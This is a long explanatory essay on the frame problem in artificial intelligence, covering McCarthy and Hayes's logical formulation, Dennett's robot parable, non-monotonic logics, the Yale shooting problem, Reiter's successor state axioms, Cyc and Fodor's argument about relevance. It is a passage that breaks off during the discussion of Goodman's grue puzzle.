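# The frame problem, common sense and the prospects of general AI systems in open-ended environments

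## What the frame problem is and what common sense adds to it

The frame problem is a difficulty in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind about how a reasoner keeps track of a changing world. The name covers two problems. The computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) introduced it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* for the difficulty of describing in logic what an action changes without also writing down everything the action leaves unchanged. This is the *technical frame problem*. Philosophers later used the name for a wider question, which is how a thinker that knows a great many things finds the few that matter to the situation at hand when it has no time to go through the rest. This is the *relevance problem*, and its best-known statement is in *Cognitive Wheels* by the philosopher Dennett (1984).

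Logicians have largely solved the technical problem, but the relevance problem is still disputed. People who cite "the frame problem" as an obstacle to general AI usually mean the relevance problem.

### The technical frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a certain plan would reach its goal. Such a program needs formulas for the effects of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives two, one for painting an object and one for moving it:

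- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Suppose we describe actions with two formulas: painting an object a color gives it that color, and moving an object to a place puts it there. Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Any adult would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the formulas imply only that it is in the garden. A deduction is valid only if its conclusion is true in every conceivable world where its premises are true, and both formulas are true in a world where moving an object always turns it green. In that world, A is blue after it is painted but green when it reaches the garden.

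The direct remedy is to rule it out by hand, with a formula for each thing that an action leaves alone. These formulas are *frame axioms*, and the example needs two of them:

- If x has colour c before Move(x, p), then x still has colour c afterwards.
- If x is at position p before Paint(x, c), then x is still at p afterwards.

The right conclusion now follows, but the number of axioms is a problem. Logicians call a property that can change over time, such as colour or position, a *fluent*. Since most actions leave most fluents unchanged, M actions and N fluents need almost M × N frame axioms. With 100 actions and 50 fluents, there are 5,000 pairs. If each action changes two fluents, 200 of those pairs are real effects, and each of the other 4,800 needs an axiom stating that the action leaves the fluent unchanged. Adding one more fluent, such as temperature, can add another 100 axioms.

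McCarthy and Hayes met the difficulty when they tried to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation with the person at the other end. The proof failed until they added hypotheses about what looking up a number leaves unchanged: the caller still has a telephone, and the other person is still at home. They admitted that these additions were "quite ad hoc". Gryz's (2013) philosophical survey, *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, adds the objection that frame axioms depend on context. An axiom that lifting one block off another leaves a third block clear is normally true, but it is false if the lifting causes something to fall on the third block.

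One would instead like to write a single default rule, the *law of inertia*: a fluent keeps its value unless there is reason to think that something has changed it. McCarthy and Hayes had already outlined this idea in one of their proposals, which was to list the fluents that an action changes and presume the others unchanged. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because a new premise never removes an old conclusion. The law of inertia has an open-ended list of exceptions. Moving an object preserves its colour unless it is moved into a pot of paint, and a reasoner that learns about the paint has to withdraw its earlier conclusion. A logic that permits this is a *non-monotonic logic*.

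### Side effects and missing conditions

The law of inertia gives reliable results only if the list of changes it starts from is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot updates the position of the cup and presumes that everything else, including the room temperature, the teapot and the date, is unchanged. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the law of inertia leads the robot to keep the spoon's old location in its database. Working out the indirect effects of an action is called the *ramification problem*.

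A designer can add the rule that a cup's contents move with the cup. Dennett considers a similar repair for a model of someone carrying a plate of turkey to the table. If the model updates only the plate's location, the turkey stays in the kitchen. He grants that one can patch the definition of "bring" or "plate", but each patch creates problems in other cases, and nobody has a good rule for when to stop patching and look for another approach.

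The *qualification problem* concerns the conditions an action needs to succeed. McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that, in the telephone example, someone may have torn the page out of the directory or inked over the number, the telephone system may be out of order, or the person at the other end may suddenly have fallen ill. For each mishap, one can add a clause that excludes it and then think of another mishap.

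McCarthy later illustrated the point with an old puzzle, in a passage that Dennett quotes at length. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A listener suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't exclude one. When the questioner rules out bridges, the listener proposes a helicopter. When the questioner gives him the standard solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak or no oars. His objections are logically fair, but ordinary people never raise them, because they assume that the boat works and that the puzzle mentions everything relevant. They can also drop the assumption at once if somebody adds, "I forgot to tell you, there are no oars."

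Researchers still use these distinctions. *ProRAC* (2025) examines how language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) reason about actions. It sorts the models' typical errors under the frame, ramification and qualification problems.

### Dennett's three robots

So far the difficulty could pass for bookkeeping. Dennett opens his essay with a story meant to show that it goes further.

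A robot called R1 has one task, to fend for itself. Its designers let it learn that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. R1 finds the room and the key, and plans to get the battery by pulling out the wagon it sits on. R1 acts at once and gets the battery out before the explosion, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this fact in its memory, but it never concluded that pulling out the wagon would bring the bomb out along with the battery.

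The designers build their next robot, R1D1 (the robot-deducer), to work out the side effects of its actions as well as the intended effects. They put it in the same predicament, and it forms the same plan and starts to deduce what would follow. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels, when the bomb explodes.

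The designers decide that the robot must learn to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. They develop a method for tagging each implication as one or the other and install it in a third model, R2D1, the robot-relevant-deducer. They are surprised to find R2D1 sitting outside the room that contains the ticking bomb. When they yell at it to do something, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has determined to be irrelevant. It adds each new one it finds to the list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off.

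R1's mistake is a case of the ramification problem. It assumes too early that the rest of the world will stay as it was. R1D1 corrects this by leaving nothing out, so it spends its time on the kind of non-effect that frame axioms describe, such as the walls staying the same colour. R2D1's designers understand that relevance matters, but they treat it as one more property to check for each item, and a robot that must inspect every implication before dismissing it saves no time by dismissing it. Dennett supports this with a remark by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that adding axioms about relevance doesn't stop a logical system from deriving unwanted theorems, but only lets it derive further theorems about how irrelevant those are.

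A better notation would not have saved R1D1. With a logic in which the law of inertia takes one line, it would no longer have to prove that the walls keep their colour, but it would still have to discover, among everything it could work out about the wagon, that the bomb is on it. Better knowledge of the world would not be enough either. Dennett supposes that R1D1 has the exact probability of every effect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. All of these are correct, but only the last matters, and the robot has no quick way to find it. The remaining problem is how to find the relevant fact in time, rather than how to write facts down.

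The robots in Dennett's story store their knowledge as explicit sentences and deduce consequences one after another. The story shows that this procedure fails when there is a lot to know and little time. It does not show that every possible procedure would fail, and Dennett does not claim that it does. He says that he has no solution, but that one would have to be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and still chooses well.

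Some AI researchers objected when philosophers borrowed their term. Hayes called the wider issue "the whole pudding", and *Frame Problem*, an encyclopedia article by the philosopher Lormand (1998), reports that Hayes and his colleague Drew McDermott protested that the philosophers' questions had no connection with the original one. This seems right as a point about logic, because a formalism can handle non-effects neatly and give no help with relevance. But McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 paper divided intelligence into an "epistemological" part, which represents facts, and a "heuristic" part, which uses them to decide what to do. The paper dealt only with the epistemological part, and much of the relevance problem lies in the heuristic part.

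*Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) defines the wider problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act with a sensitivity to relevance that depends on context, a definition that does not mention logic. If a robot takes the teacup out of the cupboard to make tea, the relevant change is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant change is the bare patch of shelf. Philosophers have drawn quite different arguments from this dependence on context. Jerry Fodor held that any belief might turn out to be relevant to any other, while Hubert Dreyfus argued that recognising a context requires a wider context, and so on without end.

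### Common sense: having a fact and using it

A person in R1's place would see the bomb on the wagon and think of little else. That person has common sense, which is the knowledge of objects, people and consequences that most adults share and rarely state, together with the ability to apply it. People rarely state it because, as the *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) puts it, there is "no need to state the obvious". Someone who reads "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" understands that the speaker was flying, not the canyon. According to Dennett, making a midnight snack relies on the same kind of knowledge, such as that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar cannot also spread the mayonnaise, and that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives.

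*What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) compares published definitions of the concept, which disagree about what it covers. McCarthy gave "London is in the south of England" as an example, while a later survey by Ernest Davis distinguishes commonsense knowledge from encyclopedic knowledge. This disagreement matters less for the frame problem than the distinction between having knowledge and applying it, which McCarthy drew in a short note, *Definition of common sense for Kay Mills* (1984). Common sense *knowledge* includes the fact that an egg has a shell, a white and a yolk, and what happens to it when someone boils or drops it, while common sense *ability* is the use of such knowledge.

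Most of the early work on common sense went into collecting knowledge. Cyc, a project that began in Texas in 1984, aimed to enter about 100 million everyday assertions by hand, such as that water flows downhill. As many as 30 people worked on it at a time, and after six years they had entered more than one million. Gryz observes that such a store is useless to a machine without some mechanism for applying it to real problems. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, make this their central complaint about the field. They define common sense as the ability to make effective use of everyday, experiential knowledge for practical goals. They stress "effective use" because someone can know whether a grizzly bear outweighs a wheelbarrow and only be good at trivia. When we tell a person to use common sense, we are asking him to let background knowledge influence what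 he does next, often just after something odd has interrupted a routine. They consider an AI system that draws inferences from facts only a kind of calculator if its user has to select the facts.

McCarthy's 2006 draft *Information in Artificial Intelligence* has a good example of the missing step. A woman at the butcher's counter is shopping for dinner. Her son, who is arriving by plane that afternoon, likes steak, and she decides to check whether his flight is on time. Buying meat has nothing to do with airlines. She may have known for years how to look up a flight, and common sense brings that knowledge to mind at the meat counter.

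This affects how one could test for common sense. Asking R1 "Will the bomb move if the wagon moves?" would point it to the fact it overlooked, and it might well have answered correctly. Dennett proposes looking instead at what an agent would do if circumstances were different, such as whether it would still make the sandwich if it had learned that the turkey was poisoned, or whether it would be surprised to find the beer glass glued to the shelf. An agent that behaves differently in such cases without being prompted is using what it knows.

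### What makes an environment open-ended

R1D1 would do quite well at chess. The board has 64 squares, the rules fix what each piece can do, and nothing off the board can affect the position. The number of possible games is enormous, but a designer can write down in advance everything that could be relevant to a move. The *blocks world*, a standard test case in early AI, is smaller still, with some blocks, a table, and relations such as On(x, y). *Information in Artificial Intelligence* points out that its language cannot express that one block is partly on another. This is harmless as long as the program never places a block that way.

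An *open-ended environment* is a setting whose relevant objects, events and rules nobody can list in advance. Kitchens and city streets are examples. Brachman and Levesque count other drivers, dogs, signs, weather and road conditions among the things that a self-driving car must cope with on a city street. Openness does not depend on size or difficulty. Buying groceries is an open problem, though people find it easy. Finding the shortest route through fifty cities is a hard computation, but the problem is closed because only the cities and the distances between them matter.

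McCarthy contrasted bounded situations, in which a person decides beforehand which phenomena a program will take into account, with open ones, in which the program has to do this itself. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, had concepts for diseases, symptoms and drugs but none for individual patients, so a doctor could not tell it that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died. If that mattered, a programmer would have to redesign it. People have no one outside to redesign them, so they have to take in new phenomena by themselves, and McCarthy thought that a machine with human-level ability would need to do the same. His earlier note *What is common sense?* (1988) builds this requirement into its definition of common sense as the ability to decide what to do when information is incomplete and there is no fixed limit on what may be relevant.

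Other fields use the word differently. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, *open-ended* often describes a training system that keeps producing new challenges for an agent to learn from, as in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) objects that such frameworks usually assume a series of fixed environments that resemble one another, whereas openness in the economist's sense involves events with no statistical relation to anything that came before. That is a much harder condition, and most of daily life probably falls somewhere in between, since even a street that is new to the car has much in common with other streets.

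### Three claims about general AI

Three conclusions about general AI systems get drawn from the frame problem, and writers often slide from one to another.

The boldest claim is that general AI is impossible because no machine could find what is relevant in an open-ended world. The failures of R1 or of any actual system can't establish this, since it requires an argument about every possible machine. Dennett noted in 1984 that critics were tempted to declare AI dead because of the frame problem. He thought they had misunderstood the problem, which in his view faces everyone who believes that thinking is a physical process and should be explainable. People usually do find what is relevant. If they do it by physical means, then at least one kind of physical system can, although this leaves open whether a computer program can too.

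A more modest claim is that general AI needs a different design from the present one. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) proposes that systems should learn what is relevant from feedback, by interacting with physical or abstract environments. Brachman and Levesque ask for an architecture that governs which piece of knowledge an agent consults next and when it gives up and tries something else. Anyone who recommends a better design has already rejected the impossibility claim. A case for a new design also needs more than a list of things that current systems get wrong. It needs a reason to think that the new design would get them right and that improving the existing one would not. The impossibility claim and the design claim are easy to confuse. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) calls the frame problem a dilemma past which neither symbolic nor statistical AI "of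 current form" can proceed. This sounds like an impossibility claim, but the qualifier "of current form" makes it a claim about design.

Another view is that general AI systems will be possible, perhaps with existing designs, but still unreliable. They would do most things well and occasionally overlook a fact that any adult would have noticed. This unreliability is a matter of degree, to be judged by error rates and the consequences of errors, and compared with that of people, who also make mistakes. Dennett gives the example of people who plan how to get a piano upstairs and then meet a foreseeable obstacle halfway. He suspects that we stay out of trouble less by planning well than by checking our progress often and remembering stories about fools. He asks that an intelligent agent's expectations be "reliable but not foolproof". How reliable they need to be depends on what the agent is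 handling, since a robot that forgets the bomb on the wagon makes the same mistake as one that forgets the spoon in the teacup but can do far more harm.

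## The view that the frame problem was a problem of logic and has been solved

Many logicians regard the technical frame problem as solved, and think that the philosophers who later wrote about relevance were discussing a different problem. Gryz quotes Hayes as saying that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". The logician Murray Shanahan, whose 1997 book is titled *Solving the Frame Problem*, writes more mildly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the technical problem is "more-or-less solved".

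A solution has to relieve two burdens that Brachman and Levesque (2005) list in their teaching slides. Someone has to think of all the frame axioms, and the program has to reason efficiently with them.

### Assuming that things are normal

Classical logic never withdraws a conclusion, so it cannot express the law of inertia with its open-ended exceptions. McCarthy's proposal of the 1980s was to write the law as an ordinary formula with an escape clause, and to deal with the escape clause separately. The formula uses a predicate AB, for "abnormal":

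- If fluent f holds in situation s, and event e is not abnormal with respect to f in s, then f still holds after e.

Nothing follows from this alone, although it looks like a replacement for all the frame axioms. To conclude that an object keeps its colour when someone moves it, a reasoner needs to know that moving is not abnormal with respect to colour, and no axiom states that. A designer who added such a statement for every pair of action and fluent would be restating the frame axioms in another form.

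*Circumscription* is McCarthy's method for getting these statements without writing them. A *model* of the axioms is any way the world could be that makes them all true. Circumscription keeps only the models that are minimal in abnormality. A model is minimal if no other model lacks some of its abnormalities without adding new ones. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model. Suppose the only abnormality that the axioms require is a change of colour when an object goes into a pot of paint. Moving an object to the garden is then normal, so the object keeps its colour. If the reasoner later learns that there is a pot of paint at the spot where the object is put, the minimal models change and the conclusion no longer follows.

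The idea is close to the *closed-world assumption*, that whatever is not stated or derivable is false. Travellers make this assumption when they see no 3 a.m. train in a timetable and conclude that there isn't one.

Raymond Reiter had proposed another non-monotonic logic, *default logic*, in 1980. It adds rules of inference that apply only if their conclusion is consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts. His rule for the frame problem, the *frame default*, lets a reasoner conclude that a fluent that held before an action still holds after it, unless something contradicts that conclusion. Lifschitz illustrates the rule in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* with three people. Alice is in a room, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob enters. The frame default lets the reasoner conclude that Alice is still in the room, and its counterpart for false fluents that Carol is still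 outside. The counterpart does not apply to Bob, because an axiom specifies that anyone who enters the room is then in it.

Reiter published the rule without having tried it on a particular domain. McCarthy, however, applied circumscription to a blocks world in which a program could move and paint the blocks. He hoped that in every minimal model, moving a block would leave all the colours and the other blocks' positions unchanged. Lifschitz reports that this did not hold.

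### The Yale shooting problem

A much simpler example was enough to show what goes wrong. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, described a person and a gun with four axioms:

- At the start the person is alive.
- After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
- If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and the shot is abnormal with respect to his being alive.
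- A fluent persists through any event that is not abnormal with respect to it.

Someone loads the gun, waits for a while and shoots. Anybody who reads this expects the person to die. But two histories satisfy the axioms with as little abnormality as possible:

| | Expected history | Rival history |
|---|---|---|
| Start | alive | alive |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
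| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the shot ends his being alive | the wait ends the gun's being loaded |

Every possible history contains an abnormality. If the gun is still loaded when someone fires it, the shot is abnormal, and if it is no longer loaded, the wait was abnormal. Neither history's abnormalities include all of the other's, so both histories are minimal. Circumscription therefore supports only what is true in both, that the person is alive until the shot and either alive or dead after it.

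We reach the rival history by reasoning backwards. People normally stay alive, so if we assume that the person survives the shot, the gun must have become unloaded during the wait. We would dismiss this, since nothing happened during the wait that could unload a gun. Circumscription does not exclude it, because it compares sets of abnormalities without regard to when they occur. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes when they restated the problem in Reiter's default logic and in the non-monotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent.

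Yoav Shoham suggested preferring the histories in which abnormalities come as late as possible. This gives the right answer here, because the shot comes after the wait. Hanks and McDermott pointed out that this preference might not be right in general. If several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. Their deeper complaint was that a logician first decides on other grounds which history is correct, and then designs a criterion that selects it. The criterion is then the real theory of the reasoning, and the circumscription axioms are "hopefully harmless decorations". The original hope had been for a simple, general extension of logic that would give sensible defaults in any subject.

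The example produced a large literature but slow progress. Erik Sandewall compiled a dozen or so test problems, and in 1991 he judged that most of the popular approaches failed on them and that little had changed since 1986. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, quotes this assessment and then argues that classical logic can handle nearly all of the test problems.

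### Reiter's successor state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that does not use non-monotonic logic. He called it "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the paper's title. Soutchanski (2025) derives it in a few steps in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, a lecture that uses some of Reiter's slides.

Take a fluent F, an action a and a situation s. Collect all the ways in which an action can make F true into one condition, γ⁺, and all the ways in which an action can make it false into another, γ⁻. The ordinary effect axioms for F then reduce to two:

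- If γ⁺ holds of a in s, F is true after a.
- If γ⁻ holds of a in s, F is false after a.

Neither gives any information about an action that satisfies neither condition, which is the frame problem again. Reiter now adds the *completeness assumption*: the effect axioms cover every way in which F can change. This licenses two more formulas, which reason from a change back to its cause:

- If F was false before a and is true after it, γ⁺ held.
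- If F was true before a and is false after it, γ⁻ held.

Logicians call such formulas *explanation closure axioms*, and Andrew Haas and Schubert had proposed them before Reiter. Provided that γ⁺ and γ⁻ never hold together, the four formulas amount to a single one, the *successor state axiom* for F:

F(after a) ↔ γ⁺ ∨ (F(before a) ∧ ¬γ⁻)

In words, F holds after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it held before and the action does not make it false. The right-to-left direction holds because γ⁺ makes F true by the effect axiom, and if F held before and γ⁻ does not hold, then by completeness nothing made F false. For the left-to-right direction, suppose F holds after the action. If F did not hold before, γ⁺ must have held, by completeness. If F did hold before, γ⁻ cannot have held, or F would now be false.

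The axiom for colour has the same shape. Object x has colour c after action a if and only if

- a is painting x in colour c, or
- x had colour c before, and a is not painting x in some other colour.

A similar axiom for position has moving in place of painting. Object A starts out red and in the house. After someone paints it blue, it is blue and still in the house, because painting is not moving. After someone then moves it to the garden, it is in the garden and still blue, because moving it is not painting it another colour. This conclusion does not follow from the two original effect formulas.

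Reiter needs fewer axioms because the variable a stands for any action. The axiom for colour covers opening a door, turning on a light and, in Soutchanski's example, electing a new prime minister, without mentioning any of them. A designer can add another action that doesn't affect colour without changing the colour axiom. Soutchanski puts the worst case for explicit frame axioms at two for every pair of action and fluent, one for the fluent staying true and one for it staying false. With 100 actions and 50 fluents, that is 10,000 axioms. Reiter needs 150, of which 50 are successor state axioms and 100 give the actions' preconditions.

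This count leaves out the axioms stating that differently named actions are different, which the reasoner needs to infer that moving is not painting. There are nearly 5,000 such pairs among 100 actions, but the axioms all follow one pattern, so a program can generate them without anyone having to think about what moving does to colour.

The Yale shooting problem also disappears. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if either the action loads it, or it was loaded before and the action does not unload it. Waiting does not unload the gun, so it is still loaded when it is fired, and the rival history contradicts this axiom.

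### Why working programs rarely met the problem

Most programmers never wrote a frame axiom. A chess program that moves a knight changes the entries for two squares and does not prove that the other 62 are unchanged. McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most symbolic AI programs use some version of it. The program keeps one description of the current situation and alters only the parts that an action changes. It needs no separate law of inertia, because a value in computer memory stays the same until something overwrites it. McCarthy and Hayes could not rely on this because they wanted to prove statements about each new situation, and nothing is known about a new situation until someone proves it.

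This difference also affects speed. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor state axioms with solving the "representational" frame problem and treats the "inferential" one as a further task. To produce a full description of the state after each action, a reasoner with 50 fluents has to apply 50 axioms, mostly to confirm that fluents have not changed. Thielscher instead writes axioms that update the description of the whole state, which brings the logic closer to what the sleeping-dog programs already did.

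Reiter's frame default of 1980 was eventually used in working programs too. Lifschitz dates this development to 1987, when two researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already contained something very similar to default logic. Prolog treats "not p" as established when it tries to prove p and fails. A single line of code can therefore express the frame default that a person is in the room afterwards if he was in it before and the program cannot show that he is out. Given the facts about Alice and Bob and asked who is in the room, Prolog lists both.

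Rules of this kind also avoid the trouble with the gun, because they allow inference in only one direction. A program can infer the death from the loaded gun and the shot, but it cannot assume that the person survives and infer that the gun was unloaded. Because no rule lets the program infer that a gun becomes unloaded during a wait, it concludes by default that the gun stays loaded.

By 2001 the method had a practical use in the RCS Advisor, a logic program for the Reaction Control System, which manoeuvred the Space Shuttle in space. The program checked whether the shuttle could still perform a manoeuvre after several parts of the system had failed. Lifschitz explains why its designers used the frame default rather than explanation closure. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and all other changes follow from rules about how the device works. The frame default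 can handle these indirect effects, while explanation closure is hard to extend to them. The technique therefore handled at least one real case of the ramification problem in a complicated machine.

### What someone has to list first

Reiter's qualifier "sometimes" reflects several significant restrictions. According to Soutchanski, the method applies only to simple actions that happen one at a time and have definite outcomes. It cannot represent a coin flip or how long an action takes. The designer must also work out indirect effects in advance and write them in as direct ones. Logicians have extended the method to address several of these limits, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the remaining work as improving a method that is already adequate for logic-based AI.

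Better logic does not make the completeness assumption true. Suppose that someone moves the red object A into a pot of blue paint. The colour axiom above lists painting as the only way to change a colour, so it implies that A is still red. If a camera then detects that A is blue, the reasoner has a contradiction it cannot resolve, and a person has to rewrite the axiom. The frame default would not need rewriting, since a new rule about paint pots would override it. But until someone supplies either that rule or the observation, the default also leads to the wrong conclusion that A is still red.

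Schubert, who helped invent explanation closure, accepts that the completeness assumption breaks down in realistically complex domains. In a simple world, a wall changes colour only if someone paints or wallpapers it. In a richer one, someone may also spray, tile or panel it, or its colour may change through decay. He therefore prefers to list the possible causes of a change without claiming that the list exactly matches the known effects of actions. For example, a robot that goes to a table also ends up next to whatever stands near the table, so he would write only that the robot comes to be next to a thing by going to it or to something near it.

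He also has a good reply to anyone who thinks this ruins the approach, which is that axioms about effects are just as fallible. A person with paint and a brush may fail to paint the wall because the paint has dried out, the brush is the wrong size or somebody interferes, yet even the critics still write axioms about what painting does. Schubert asks only for "practical certainty", such as I have about whether anyone has painted the wall when I have been in the room all afternoon. Axioms that turn out to be wrong can be corrected.

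A second kind of completeness concerns which actions took place. To illustrate it, Schubert adds the sentence "Between loading and firing, another action either did or did not take place" to the shooting story. This is true of any story, so it adds nothing logically. But a reader who meets it is no longer sure that the gun was loaded, because it undermines the assumption that the storyteller is mentioning everything important. Schubert therefore adds an explicit axiom listing the actions that occurred. With this and explanation closure, he gets the expected answers to Sandewall's problems in classical logic, except for one version of McCarthy's problem about a potato in a car's tailpipe, for which he suggests using probabilities.

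In each of his examples of practical certainty, someone has already judged what is relevant, and the logic starts from that judgment. An observer in the room notices what matters, a storyteller leaves out nothing important, or a planner keeps other people away from the wall. The Space Shuttle example is similar, since engineers had designed the control system and could describe its switches and wires. Logicians are entitled to start from such judgments, because their problem was how to state the non-effects of actions once the effects are known. In an open-ended environment nobody can complete the list of effects, and Reiter's method offers no way to extend it.

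Some people doubt the narrower claim too. Gryz quotes the computer scientist Leora Morgenstern's 1996 judgement that the solutions "have all failed in at least one respect". In his own example, Hermann speaks Pennsylvania Dutch and therefore German. Pennsylvania Dutch speakers are usually born in Pennsylvania, while German speakers are usually born outside the United States. Default logic allows either conclusion about Hermann's birthplace, though a sensible person would conclude that he was born in Pennsylvania. Adding a principle that the more specific default wins would give the right answer, but this is the move that Hanks and McDermott complained of, choosing a principle because one already knows the answer. Gryz thinks the missing ingredient is an ability to tell which information is relevant in a context. The example is a fair objection to default logic as a general account of common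 sense, but a weaker objection to the claim about the frame problem, because it involves no action or change.

### Cyc and the length of the list

Cyc was the largest attempt to write down by hand so much about the world that the remaining gaps would not matter. Its staff went through newspaper articles, encyclopedia entries and advertisements sentence by sentence and recorded what a reader must already know to understand them, for example that putting a hand into fire hurts and that nobody can walk through a closed door. At the pace of the first six years, they would have needed almost 600 more years to enter all the assertions they had planned.

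Soon after those six years, the project left the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, where it began. Douglas Lenat, who had led it from the start, continued it at a company called Cycorp until his death in 2023. Gryz calls the results "rather unimpressive" given the resources used, and cites a 2001 description of Cyc as one of the most controversial projects in the history of AI.

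Cyc's assertions have open-ended exceptions of their own, which was probably a greater difficulty than slow typing. An actor can walk through a closed door if it is a paper one on a stage set, for example, so each assertion needs the same protection as the law of inertia. Adding assertions does help, since a reasoner that knows about paint pots will make fewer mistakes about colour than one that knows only about brushes. But it can't establish the completeness assumption, which is a claim about what is missing from the list.

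## The view that no computation can find what is relevant

Reiter's method works once somebody has listed the ways in which a fluent can change. Jerry Fodor argued that no computer program could make such judgements for itself in an open-ended world, because no computation can pick out what is relevant from everything a thinker knows. He argued this despite having spent much of his career defending the *computational theory of mind*, which holds that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols, and which he had called "the only game in town". He developed his argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), a 1987 essay and *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). His subject was human psychology, but if the argument is sound, it applies to any machine that works by computation.

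### Fodor's argument

Fodor starts by distinguishing thinking from simpler mental processes. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) gives the example of an old friend who jabs a finger towards your eye. You know he would never hurt you, but you blink anyway, because the blink reflex has no access to what you know about him. Perception is similar. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. Fodor calls such processes *encapsulated*, meaning that they can draw on only a limited part of what the person knows. An encapsulated process has little trouble with relevance because it has so little information to search. A chess player's choice of move, however, depends on whether she wants to win, on what she thinks her opponent believes, and potentially on anything else she knows.

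His argument about thinking has five premises:

1. Any belief may turn out to bear on any other.
2. Some properties that matter to what we should believe or do depend on the whole system of our beliefs.
3. A computation responds only to the local form of the symbols it works on.
4. Checking the whole system of beliefs every time is infeasible.
5. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, that narrows the search must already know what is relevant.

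If all five are true, no computation can find what is relevant across an open-ended range of tasks. Fodor adds that people do find it, quickly and with reasonable accuracy. He concludes that human thinking is, in general, probably not computation, and that it is a mystery what cognitive science should try next.

Premise 1 is what Fodor calls *isotropy*. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, gives an example of two seemingly unrelated facts. Tonight's football result is evidence about whether there is beer in your friend's fridge if his favourite team was playing and he drinks too much whenever it wins. Suitable background beliefs can connect any two facts in this way, so nobody can rule out a belief in advance as irrelevant to a question.

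The properties in premise 2 include a theory's simplicity, its conservatism (how little of what one already believes one must give up to accept it) and relevance. "The ferry isn't running" matters to somebody who planned to spend the weekend on an island but not to somebody who planned to stay at home, although the sentence is the same for both. A computer has access only to the sentence's form. Samuels (2018), in *Classical Computational Models*, compares such computation to multiplication at school, where the rules apply to written digits rather than to the numbers they stand for, so switching to Roman numerals would require different rules. The form of the ferry sentence doesn't show whether it matters to someone, so a program has to compare it with that person's other beliefs and intentions.

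If any belief may matter, the program apparently has to compare it with all of them. Fodor calls this "vastly too large a space to have to search" when one only wants to know whether the clouds are a reason to take an umbrella. The search takes longest if the program has to consider beliefs in combination, as in the football example, where the result matters only together with two other beliefs. Fifty beliefs have 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about a thousand trillion. A computer that tested a billion subsets a second would need 13 days. With 60 beliefs it would need more than 36 years, and with 100, which is far fewer than any adult has, about 40 trillion years.

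Fodor objects to the obvious remedy, a heuristic that considers only some of the beliefs, because a rule for picking out the useful ones presupposes a judgement about which are useful. A system with several heuristics must also decide which to apply, and anything it knows might bear on that decision too. In practice programmers make these judgements, choosing case by case which properties to put in the database, and Fodor calls their choices "unsystematic and unprincipled".

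### Hamlet's problem and the fridgeon

Fodor calls the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A robot needs a way to tell when it has found everything its action changed. R1 stopped thinking too early, and R1D1 was still thinking when the bomb exploded. A limit of ten seconds or a thousand deductions would make the robot stop, but it would not make the robot any more likely to have considered the bomb. Fodor also points out that the problem is not specific to action, since a thinker must fit any new fact into what it already believes, whether or not it caused the fact.

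In his 1987 essay, Fodor also attacks the law of inertia. We accept the law because most things stay the same when somebody acts. But whether they do depends on what we count as things and properties. Fodor defines a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a tiny action has changed an astronomical number of facts. We would like to say that being a fridgeon is not a real property, but Fodor asks what principle excludes it.

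The puzzle resembles one that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1954. Suppose the word *grue* applies only to green things before midnight tonight and only to blue things after it. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. If this entitles us to conclude that all emeralds are green, it seems to entitle us equally to conclude that all emeralds are grue and will therefore be blue tomorrow. Goodman concluded that inference from past cases works only with the right predicates, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Fodor to have shown much the same about the law of inertia. The philosopher James Fetzer went further and claimed that the frame problem is simply an instance of the problem of induction, but Hayes disputed this.

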